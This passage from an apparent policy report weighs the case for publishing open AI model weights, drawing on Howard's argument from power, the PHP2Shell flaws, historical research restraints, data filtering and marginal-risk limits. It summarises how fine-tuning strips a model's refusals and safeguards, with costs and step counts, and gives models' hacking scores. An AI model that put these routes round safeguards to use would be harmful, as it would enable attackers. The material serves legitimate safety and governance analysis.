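Mozilla published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October 2023, the day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI and the day before a UK summit on AI safety opened. Its signatories admitted that malicious people can abuse open models, but said they can abuse proprietary ones too. They claimed that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that hasty regulation can concentrate power. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm. They wanted more independent research, better tools for regulators to monitor large systems, and lower barriers for new companies.

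The statement collected 1,821 signatures. Its signatories included the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, the digital ministers of France and Taiwan, and Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales. Bruce Schneier, who later criticized the Open Source AI Definition as too lax, also signed. Seven of the first 82 people on Mozilla's list worked for Mistral, Meta or Hugging Face, whose businesses involved open models. People with principled reasons and people with commercial ones could sign the same text.

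They could do so partly because the text left many questions open. The signatories acknowledged "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", and did not say whether developers should publish every model. Someone can believe that secrecy is not the only path to safety and still want a developer to withhold a particular model. The following March, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology made a more specific request. They asked the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in considering whether to regulate the publication of open models, which is less than asking for no regulation.

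### Howard's argument from power

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made the argument about power in much more detail in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most advanced models.

Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm. If regulators insist on such a guarantee, he argues, the public will get only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT, while people inside the company keep the full model. Those people can do more with it than their customers can, and can use it to build the next one faster. If AI becomes extremely powerful, Howard expects such groups to become more powerful than any state. Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026 relies on a similar fear.

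Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. It would be gravely dangerous for a few people to control very powerful AI.
2. Restrictions on release give a few people that control.
3. Publishing weights spreads power widely enough to prevent this.
4. Publishing does not create dangers as great as the ones it prevents.

If all four are true, publishing is safer than restricting. Howard spends most of his essay on the first two, but his conclusion also depends on the other two.

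The easiest premise to accept is that control by a few is dangerous. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Companies have to obey the law, but Howard argues that a company with the full model would know far more than the officials who are supposed to restrain it. People who want limits on release often share his worry, and some also worry about what a government would do with such a model.

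### Whether limits on release concentrate power

Howard's evidence here mostly concerns licences to develop AI. A licensing board could stop a new company from training a competitive model, and Howard warns that established companies might capture the board. The agreements in this report are milder, because anyone could still train a model and sell access to it, and developers could still publish models below the danger limit.

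A fixed limit on open models could concentrate power more as time passes. Suppose the best closed model scores 60 on some scale of capability, closed models gain 20 points a year, and open ones follow six months behind, at 50. An agreement then caps open models at 60. Three years later the best closed model scores 120 and the best open one scores 60, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 60. Negotiators could reduce this problem by raising the limit as defences improve against the danger it is meant to prevent, but they should not raise it merely because closed models have become stronger.

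In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard distinguishes releasing a model, which means giving its weights and code to someone else, from deploying it, which a company can do in-house. A laboratory could therefore comply with an agreement that covers only release while using its withheld model to outdo everyone else.

Howard also argues that restrictions will fail, partly because people can steal weights through bribery or blackmail. He put the cost of training a model like GPT-4 at about $100 million, which hundreds of companies could afford, and suggested that gamers might pool their graphics chips to train one. This is hard to reconcile with his fear of control by a few, because the few will not keep control for long if so many people can get a powerful model. He answers that the rich and the unscrupulous would get it while law-abiding people made do with the narrow service.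 That would be bad, but it is a different danger from domination by a handful of companies, and it calls for better security as much as for open release. His suggestion about gamers also has little support so far, since the strongest models of 2026 come from organisations with large data centres.

### Whether publishing spreads power

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West dispute this premise in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They accept that open models can let people inspect, reuse and extend AI. But a few large companies hold most of the computing power and much of the data needed to build and run it at scale. The most popular programming tools for AI came from Meta and Google, so outsiders who build on them often produce work that those companies can easily absorb.

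Suppose a hospital and a cloud company download the same model. The hospital can afford to run one copy and the cloud company can run 100,000. If the danger is that the company will do the work of 100,000 scientists in secret, the hospital's copy offers little protection.

The hospital still gains something from open weights, because nobody can cut it off, raise its price or quietly change the model it uses. Howard worries that a company whose secret model handled most of what people read could censor it and shape their beliefs. A person with her own copy of a model is much less exposed to that, even if her copy is weaker. Open weights therefore protect people well against depending on a company, but poorly against being outcompeted by it. Howard's warning about groups stronger than any state supports open weights only if they protect against both.

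People often describe this benefit as "democratizing" AI. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguish four things the word can mean. Publishing weights helps with some more than others.

| What people want to democratize | Aim | What publishing weights contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | A lot for people with hardware, though cheap hosted access also helps |
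| Development | More people help to design and adapt AI | Anyone with modest resources can fine-tune a model, but few can train a new one |
| Profits | More people share in the money AI makes | Lower prices, though cloud companies and chipmakers may keep much of the gain |
| Governance | More people influence decisions about AI | Little, since the developer alone usually decides whether to publish |

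Governance poses a problem for Howard's argument. A developer that publishes a dangerous model gives everyone the weights but also exposes everyone to the risk without asking them. If a parliament had voted to keep the model private, publishing it would be less democratic in terms of governance than withholding it, however many people downloaded it. Seger and colleagues conclude that democratizing AI is not the same as making it widely accessible.

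### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

Howard accepts that some people would misuse a published model, but argues that most people are good, and that society would be safer if its best experts in computer security and biological weapons could use the full power of AI. He would punish harmful uses and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories. If criminals could make a pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, he would secure the printers. He admits this would be a big job, but thinks it would be smaller than restricting all the world's computers.

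A few attackers may be enough to cause mass harm. If a million people download a model and one in 100,000 wants to cause such harm, that is ten people. They need to find only one unprotected target, so everyone else has to protect every target. The good intentions of the majority help only if the defenders finish in time. If misuse can begin on the day of release and securing the printers takes three years, the attackers have three years to act.

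Punishment is also a weak deterrent against someone who expects to die or stay anonymous. Howard is right that a model cannot cause harm until somebody uses it, but a developer that publishes weights gives up any say over who uses it.

How much defenders gain from publication depends on how else they could get the model. A developer that keeps the weights private can still give security experts early access, and so a head start on attackers that they would not have if everyone received the model on the same day. Howard would object that the developer chooses the experts and might overlook those who turn out to need the model most.

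### Why scrutiny works better for code than for weights

The argument from scrutiny comes from computer security. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, a small secret that its users can change, has to stay hidden. Programmers later added that publishing code gets its mistakes fixed, because many readers will find more of them than a few. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Howard draws on this tradition when he says that relying on secrecy is ineffective and dangerous.

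Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. This is good advice for AI developers, who should not assume that nobody will ever steal their weights. But it does not show that they can safely publish those weights, because a published model has no equivalent of the secret key, and anyone can train away its refusals.

Weights are also much harder to read than code. A programmer can find the line of code that fails to check a password and rewrite it, but a model's weights are billions of numbers with no such line to fix. Outsiders mostly have to find a model's faults by testing it, and they can do much of that testing through an API.

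Software and published models differ most in how repairs take effect. The owner of a web server installs a fix because the flaw endangers the owner. When a developer improves the safeguards of a published model, an attacker keeps using the old copy. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe similarly argued that publishing software flaws often favours defenders, but that AI researchers cannot assume the same of publishing their own work.

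Supporters of openness can fairly reply that some safety research requires the weights. Researchers who have them can examine what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, or fine-tune it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss was this kind of research, and outsiders could not have done it through an ordinary API. Howard also cites researchers at Stanford and Princeton who warned that flaws in a closed model might go unnoticed until they caused harm and that relying on a few developers creates single points of failure.

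The need for public scrutiny is a strong argument for publishing the weights of moderately capable models, from which researchers can learn a great deal. The developer of a dangerous model could instead let outside researchers inspect and fine-tune the weights on its own machines. This is worse for science, because the developer chooses who gets access and could restrict what they publish, but it still provides much of the scrutiny without giving the model to attackers.

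### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a server. The episode is a useful test of the argument from scrutiny because the dates show how long it took to find the flaws and then to repair them.

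According to Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, the flaws affected every version of PHP since 2012. Anyone could have read the code during those 14 years. In 2024 five professional auditors spent 57 days on parts of it and found two related problems, but reported a way to crash a server, not a way to take it over. They kept the details out of their public report until a fix was ready.

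Fixing the deeper flaw took two years. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer first saw signs of it while working on the auditors' findings. Nobody could show that an attack would work, every proposed fix had serious drawbacks, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. The foundation called the delay a "structural failure".

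Then AI made the search much easier. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 and reported a way to take over a server on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security firm Wiz reported it on 24 August. The fix came 71 days after Calif's report. It required changes to about 200 files, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026).

Several teams could examine PHP because its code was public, which supports the argument from scrutiny. But the readers' ability seems to have mattered more than their number. Anyone could read the code for 14 years, yet nobody reported a working attack until three teams with better tools found the problem within two weeks of each other. Openness also did not prevent a single point of failure, since most of the web depended on PHP.

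The case gives less support for publishing the weights of the models that searched for the flaws. Calif worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the PHP Foundation had earlier scanned the code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, both closed models. Defenders got the kind of help Howard wanted for them, and got it before the public did. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

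The lead was not very long. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the fix. If Calif's model had been free to download on 30 July, a capable attacker might have found the flaw in August and had weeks to use it. This is only a guess, because the attack was hard to build and Calif's researchers were experts. But PHP was well known enough to be included in an OpenAI programme for auditing open-source software. The maintainers of an obscure program might never be invited, and open weights would let them audit their code without an invitation.

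The mass attack that many people feared had not come by the end of October. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits the secrecy before the release and luck. But Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls in four countries and breached a network with links to the US government. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known attacks can't settle that, since it could mean either that the alarm was excessive or that it worked.

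Repair has remained the slow part. Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of them left over from an incomplete October fix. Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) shows that the fix for another flaw, public since 23 October, was still in preparation nearly four weeks later. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors. Since July they had also had to work through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. When repair is this slow, better tools for finding flaws can make people less safe for a while, especially if attackers get the tools at the same time.

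### A secret that open-source developers agreed to keep

Before the October release, the PHP developers and the companies that had found the flaws kept them secret for about ten weeks while programmers wrote the fix. They also warned large web hosts in advance. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is common in open-source software, and few people in that field consider it a betrayal of openness. OpenAI and Wiz, which Google owns, both took part, although OpenAI and Google compete. The secrecy lasted until two days before the planned release, when the flaws' reference numbers leaked. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its own attack.

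This is encouraging for an agreement on dangerous models because it shows that people who believe in openness will accept secrecy under some conditions. In this case, the participants could check the danger for themselves, the secret was narrow, and everyone expected the secrecy to end when the fix was ready.

Withholding a model has no such obvious end. Negotiators could create one by naming the defences required before release. If the danger were hacking, the developer could let the maintainers of the 1,000 most widely used open-source programs scan their code with the model. The developer could then pay for repairs and publish the weights once most of the serious flaws were fixed. No similar list of defences exists for biological weapons, and the weights might have to stay secret much longer in that case.

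### What would change supporters' minds, and what to offer them

Someone who supports open weights because they allow public scrutiny should care most about evidence on whether the faults found get fixed. Researchers could compare the faults that outsiders find in a published model with those found through supervised access to a similar private one. If supervised access reveals nearly as many, publishing the weights adds little to scrutiny. The case for publishing is stronger if outsiders find far more faults when they have the weights, and developers use those findings to make later models safer.

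Someone who fears concentrated power should want to know whether open models have reduced it. If strong open models circulated for years while the same few companies kept their share of chips and revenue, that would support Widder, Whittaker and West. If a laboratory used a withheld model to censor critics or crush its competitors, that would support Howard. A catastrophe caused with an open model should also worry Howard, because frightened governments might respond with the central control he opposes.

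A developer that withholds a model's weights should offer safeguards that address its critics' particular fears. To reassure people who fear dependence, it could promise to sell access to everyone on equal terms, with an independent appeal for customers it cuts off. Howard would probably find this too little, because he thinks the real advantage lies with whoever has the full model. He might care more about limits on the laboratory's own use of the model, checked by outside inspectors. People who value scrutiny could ask for supervised access to the weights and a guaranteed right to publish what they find.

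Other safeguards would need government help. The Mozilla Foundation's *Sign the Petition* asks for anti-monopoly policies, fair access to AI resources, enforceable rules and AI that serves the public. A publicly funded data centre would ease the shortage of computing power more than another set of free weights would, and governments could promise one as part of an agreement.

These offers would also help to show which companies sincerely oppose concentrated power. Equal access to a competitor's model, or a research post inside its data centre, would not bring back the customers that a company lost by withholding its own weights. A company that talks about concentrated power mainly to protect its sales would therefore have little reason to accept. A refusal would be weaker evidence than an acceptance, because a sincere opponent of concentrated power might also refuse if the inspectors answered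 to the laboratory they were inspecting.

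## Advocates of openness who accept limits on dangerous releases

The open-source programmers kept the PHP flaws secret for about ten weeks. Cryptographers and virologists, who value publication at least as much, have accepted longer-lasting limits on their research. Some AI developers who publish weights also limit themselves, though they mostly try to make a model safe before release instead of withholding it.

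### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Until the 1970s, most serious American research on codes took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Then university researchers began to publish powerful encryption methods. In 1977 a letter warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that presenting such papers at its symposium might break arms export law. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the writer gave only a home address but worked for the NSA. The agency's director later denied trying to suppress the work. The institute went ahead with the presentations, though professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing.

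The government could also compel secrecy. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received an order threatening him with two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. The order gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. After protests, the government withdrew it in June 1978. Two years later the NSA objected to research proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, co-inventors of the widely used RSA encryption method, and invited them to apply to the NSA for funding instead.

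In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group, which included Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. It proposed that authors voluntarily send the NSA a copy of each paper when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA would return the paper promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even after an appeal, neither the author nor the journal had to comply.

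Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody can cleanly separate basic research in cryptography from knowledge that is directly useful in real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report to justify it.

By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the process, a large number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. The NSA saw a danger to national security in two of them and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction.

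The NSA had a stake in the matters it was judging, which would normally make researchers suspicious, but it understood the subject and the authors kept the final say. The review added little delay because it ran alongside the journal's own. Researchers also gained a new source of funding when the NSA started a programme of unclassified research grants. Those at MIT evidently minded compulsion more than scrutiny. MIT had already been sending its cryptography papers to the NSA and other experts at the same time, but when the National Science Foundation tried to make grant holders wait up to 60 days for a review of sensitive results, MIT objected and negotiated different wording.

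The scheme faced hardly any hard cases in its early years, so its record from that period shows little about how it would handle them. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, since the journal's reviewers would already have copies. Something similar happened in 1989, when the NSA objected to a paper by a Xerox researcher and John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, distributed it over computer networks. Davida said at the time that the agency had "bullied the academic community", according to MDWiki's *George Davida*. A law article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged the voluntary review a failure.

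### The pause in bird flu research

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The teams wanted to find out whether it could start a pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for.

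In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish only the general conclusions of the two papers and omit the details that would let somebody repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce the request.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and let governments discuss its risks. On 23 January 2013 they declared the pause over in countries that had settled their safety rules. The United States had not yet done so.

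The redaction, meanwhile, was never carried out. Flu researchers and health officials in countries with outbreaks needed the missing details, and the US government could not find a practical way to give the details only to them. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board examined revised versions and learned, among other things, that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board then supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, while the pause on new experiments was still in force.

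The virologists therefore gave up a year of experiments but never agreed to keep their results secret. They could accept the pause because they had designed it, it had a stated end, and many of the field's leading laboratories joined, so nobody expected to fall behind by stopping. They probably also hoped to head off stricter rules. The outsiders who judged whether the results should be published changed their advice when they received new evidence, and the researchers eventually received full credit for their discoveries. The six votes against Fouchier's paper show that agreement among the parties does not settle whether a publication is safe.

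AI developers can let a hospital use a model through an API without giving it the weights. The virologists had no such option, because health officials had to see the list of mutations to use it. Withholding weights therefore deprives legitimate users of less than redacting a paper does. But a year's delay may leave a developer with an obsolete model, whereas a flu laboratory could resume its experiments after a year with little lost.

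### Removing the knowledge before training

EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that publishes weights, code and training data together. Its Pythia models were among the few that passed the Open Source Initiative's test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) describes EleutherAI's attempt, with the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, to make a model safe to publish by keeping it from ever learning dangerous material.

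The team first searched the training documents for terms common in texts about dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a small model read the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The team then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on the unfiltered text.

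The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. When they could not compare the possible answers, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

The team then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, is applied after training and disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly disabled it, but had no such effect on the filtered models.

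The result is better than OpenAI's with gpt-oss, where halving some of the biology data made little difference. Thorough filtering seems to work better than mild filtering, although the models also differed greatly in size.

How much protection this offers depends on the attacker. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. If each chip rents for $4 an hour, that costs about $136. A safeguard that withstands $136 of fine-tuning is a real advance on those that don't, but OpenAI's researchers had imagined an attacker with millions of dollars. The questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack, and the models were small and deliberately weak. A stronger model might relearn the missing material faster.

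Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous text that somebody gives it. The filtered models did well when the questions came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the passage can read it without the model's help, but this is less reassuring if a model can combine 50 papers into a plan that its user could not have worked out.

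Principled developers should find filtering easy to accept, since it is compatible with Stallman's four freedoms. Researchers can also repeat the work, because the team published its models and filtering code. However, the developer has to filter before training, so an agreement reached after a model is finished would come too late unless the developer is willing to pay to train it again.

### Moonshot's smaller cut

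Biological weapons depend partly on specialised facts, which a filter can remove, while hacking depends more on general skill with code. Moonshot found this when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to attack software rose steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage where a model learns by trial and reward. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the source code and a short hint, and allowed three attempts to take control of each program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

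| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the model would have gained 57.2 points on its predecessor. The removal cut that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so Moonshot still published a model that was far better at hacking than its last one. This is probably about what one should expect, because an engineer who can find and repair a flaw already knows most of what an attacker needs.

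Moonshot told AsiaOne that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It also argued that open models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Removing hacking ability from the model mattered by Moonshot's own standard, because the original model would have beaten DeepSeek's and the released one did not.

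But the standard allows more capable open models as closed models improve. Maier reports that Moonshot claims K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and rated its hacking ability Critical. If Moonshot made this its rule for releases, from 3 December it could publish the weights of a model slightly less capable than Astra, without the safeguards of a hosted model.

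It is hard to tell whether Moonshot acted on principle, because few of its customers pay for the skill it removed. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI for generating malware. The proposal came too late to have caused the removal, but Moonshot may have known that the rules were coming. Even so, Moonshot measured the removal's effect and published an unflattering result, which makes it easier for outsiders to ask other developers to do the same.

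### Buterin's conditions

Vitalik Buterin sells no AI models and has defended openness at length, so his willingness to accept limits is better evidence about principled commitments. He co-founded Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform that no single company controls. In July 2025 he said he had come to prefer copyleft licences, which require people who build on shared code to share their own, because he no longer trusted companies to do so out of goodwill.

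In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin asks people to develop defensive technology faster than the technology it defends against. His examples are better vaccines, cleaner indoor air, software without exploitable flaws, and tools that help people check what they read. He calls the approach "d/acc", where "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" for acceleration. He offers it as an alternative both to building everything as fast as possible and to handing powerful AI to one trusted organisation, which he thinks would itself be dangerous.

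*d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) discusses what to do if defences are not ready in time. Buterin would first make people legally liable for the harm that AI causes. If that was not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures from several international bodies every week to keep running. The signatures would work for all such chips or for none, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines and exempt their own.

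Buterin's proposal limits computing power rather than publication, and chips already in use lack the mechanism it requires. But it shows which terms matter to him: the restriction would be temporary, leave ordinary people's computers alone, and bind the strongest companies as tightly as everyone else. A limit on open weights alone would fail the last condition, because closed laboratories could carry on. To win over someone like Buterin, the other parties would have to accept a limit on their own conduct and could not offer him payment instead.

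Unlike limits on release, his plan could still do some good after a developer had published a dangerous model. The weights would remain available, but people would have far fewer machines to run them on.

### Marginal risk as a limit

Moonshot compared its model with what was already available, and OpenAI had done much the same with gpt-oss. The best-known case for judging open models this way is by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors include people from Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla's AI company and the Open Source Initiative, as well as Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who later worked on *Deep Ignorance*. They ask anyone who warns about a misuse of open models to go through six steps:

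1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how serious the threat already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Some, for example, showed that a language model can give accurate information about dangerous viruses but did not check whether the same information was on Wikipedia.

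The method does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image generators had considerably worsened the problem of fake sexual pictures of real people, because anyone could fine-tune them to imitate a particular victim. They found little added risk from automated searches for software flaws, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That assumption was reasonable in February 2024, but it is weaker now that anyone can download a model that solves 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test.

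Marginal risk is a good test for a single release. If a hundred equally dangerous models are already free to download, withholding the next one deprives people of its benefits and protects almost nobody. But small additions to risk accumulate over a series of releases, a weakness that Wallace and colleagues recognised. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to make an open release depend on a comparison with earlier ones.

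Whether the limit actually drifts depends on the baseline, meaning whatever the developer compares its model with.

| Baseline | What happens to the limit over time |
|---|---|
| The world before modern AI, for example with 2023-level technology | Stays where it is unless defences change |
| The developer's own previous model | Rises with each of its releases |
| The best open model | Rises with each stronger open release by anyone |
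| The best closed model | Rises with closed releases, although closed models have safeguards that open ones lack |

Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including technology that existed before open models, so their method does not make the baseline drift. But developers can choose the baseline that suits them, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that their safety policies use baselines inconsistently. Meta's framework tests whether a model makes possible an attack that nobody could otherwise carry out, and a model passes more easily once a rival's model has made that attack possible. Some companies' policies go further and let them weaken their own protections after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

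Marginal risk also understates what an agreement could achieve. A reply in the online discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a blog post attacking the concept, gives the example of three developers who each independently run an 80% risk of disaster. If all three go ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. If one stops, the chance is still 1 − 0.2² = 96%, so each developer can correctly say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. If all three stop, they remove the entire 99.2% risk. Marginal risk is the relevant measure for a developer acting alone, but developers negotiating with each other need to know how much risk they could remove together.

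### The defenders' answer

People who favour judging models by marginal risk can reply that a model's danger depends on the conditions around it, so a limit that ignores those conditions will be set in the wrong place. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large international group of experts, points out that better defences could keep the marginal risk low even as models improve. If laboratories that make DNA to order checked every customer, a model that provided more information about viruses might do no more harm than its predecessor. Moonshot similarly argues that capabilities should spread gradually, so that defenders can adjust to each step.

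This argument is right about defences, but it does not justify raising the limit in response to what a competitor has published. Gradual release helps only if defenders finish adjusting to one step before the next arrives. K3.1 Pro came about three months after K3, and repairing the two PHP flaws took more than two months.

Defenders can also reply that absolute risk is too hard to estimate, and GovAI agrees that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. But measuring added risk against a fixed baseline is no harder in principle than measuring it against last month's best model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes estimating each risk first without language models, using historical rates and expert judgement, and then estimating how much the models add.

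### What a fixed limit would need

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Suppose that five in 100 novices could complete some step towards making a biological weapon with the technology of 2023, and the parties agree to withhold any model that raises this number by more than ten. The number is 14 with the best open model and 20 with a new model. The new model would pass if compared with the best open model, since it adds only six, but it adds 15 to the 2023 figure, so its developer must withhold it.

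The limit could still allow release if defences improved. If suppliers began to check their customers, and the figures fell to three with the old technology and nine with the new model, the model would add six and the developer could publish it. Like the cryptographers and virologists, supporters of openness would have a restriction that someone could end by doing something useful.

The parties would have to agree on a testing budget, since a filtered model might pass if testers spent $136 on retraining it and fail if they spent $1 million. Testers should also give the model search tools and relevant papers, because filtering offers no protection when the model has access to them. They would have to test again after any important change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison on the day of release does not show how much harm later fine-tuning could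 enable.

Someone other than the developer should judge the result, and the consequences should follow automatically. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories of expected harm, with the required responses set in advance. The cryptographers accepted a far weaker system in which they could ignore the verdict, but their papers seldom put lives at risk.

The hardest case is again a developer outside the agreement that publishes a model above the limit. If each party may then decide alone whether to follow, one outsider can end the agreement. A better rule would let the parties lift the limit only jointly, only for that danger, and only after testers confirmed that the outsider's model was as dangerous as theirs. They should not lift it just because they expect an outsider to publish. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies take their competitors'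 future models into account when assessing risk, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

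## Experiments on bargaining over sacred values

Psychologists have found that when people hold a value sacred, meaning that they refuse to trade it for money or other ordinary goods, offering them payment can make them angrier and less willing to compromise. This matters for a fixed limit on open releases because the limit would cost some developers money, and compensation is the obvious way to win their agreement. The best experiments concern land, refugees and nuclear power, so applying them to model weights takes some care.

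### Trades that people refuse to consider

The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls the exchange of something sacred for something ordinary a taboo trade-off. When both things are sacred, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients, he calls the choice tragic. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) argues that people who put a price on a friend or a child have failed as a friend or a parent, even if they don't go through with the sale.

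In their first experiment, politically active students judged 14 transactions. Five were routine, such as buying a house or paying a doctor. The other nine were taboo, such as buying votes, human organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 2.68 for the routine transactions and 4.48 for the taboo ones. Liberals, conservatives and Marxists all objected to the taboo trades. The libertarians, of whom there were only 12, hardly minded them and were angry instead at people who invent harms to third parties to justify regulation.

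In the second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver. In the taboo version, the director could spend $1 million on Johnny or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, there was only one liver, and another boy also needed it. Readers were more outraged when the director chose the equipment and salaries (5.41) than when the director chose the other boy (3.81).

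How long the director thought about it also mattered. People thought better of a director who found the decision hard in the tragic version, but worse of him in the taboo version, even if he saved Johnny. In that case, outrage was 1.51 if he decided at once and 3.43 if he agonised first. A developer whose supporters hold openness sacred might therefore lose their trust by seriously considering a large payment, even if it then refused.

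### Peace deals with and without money

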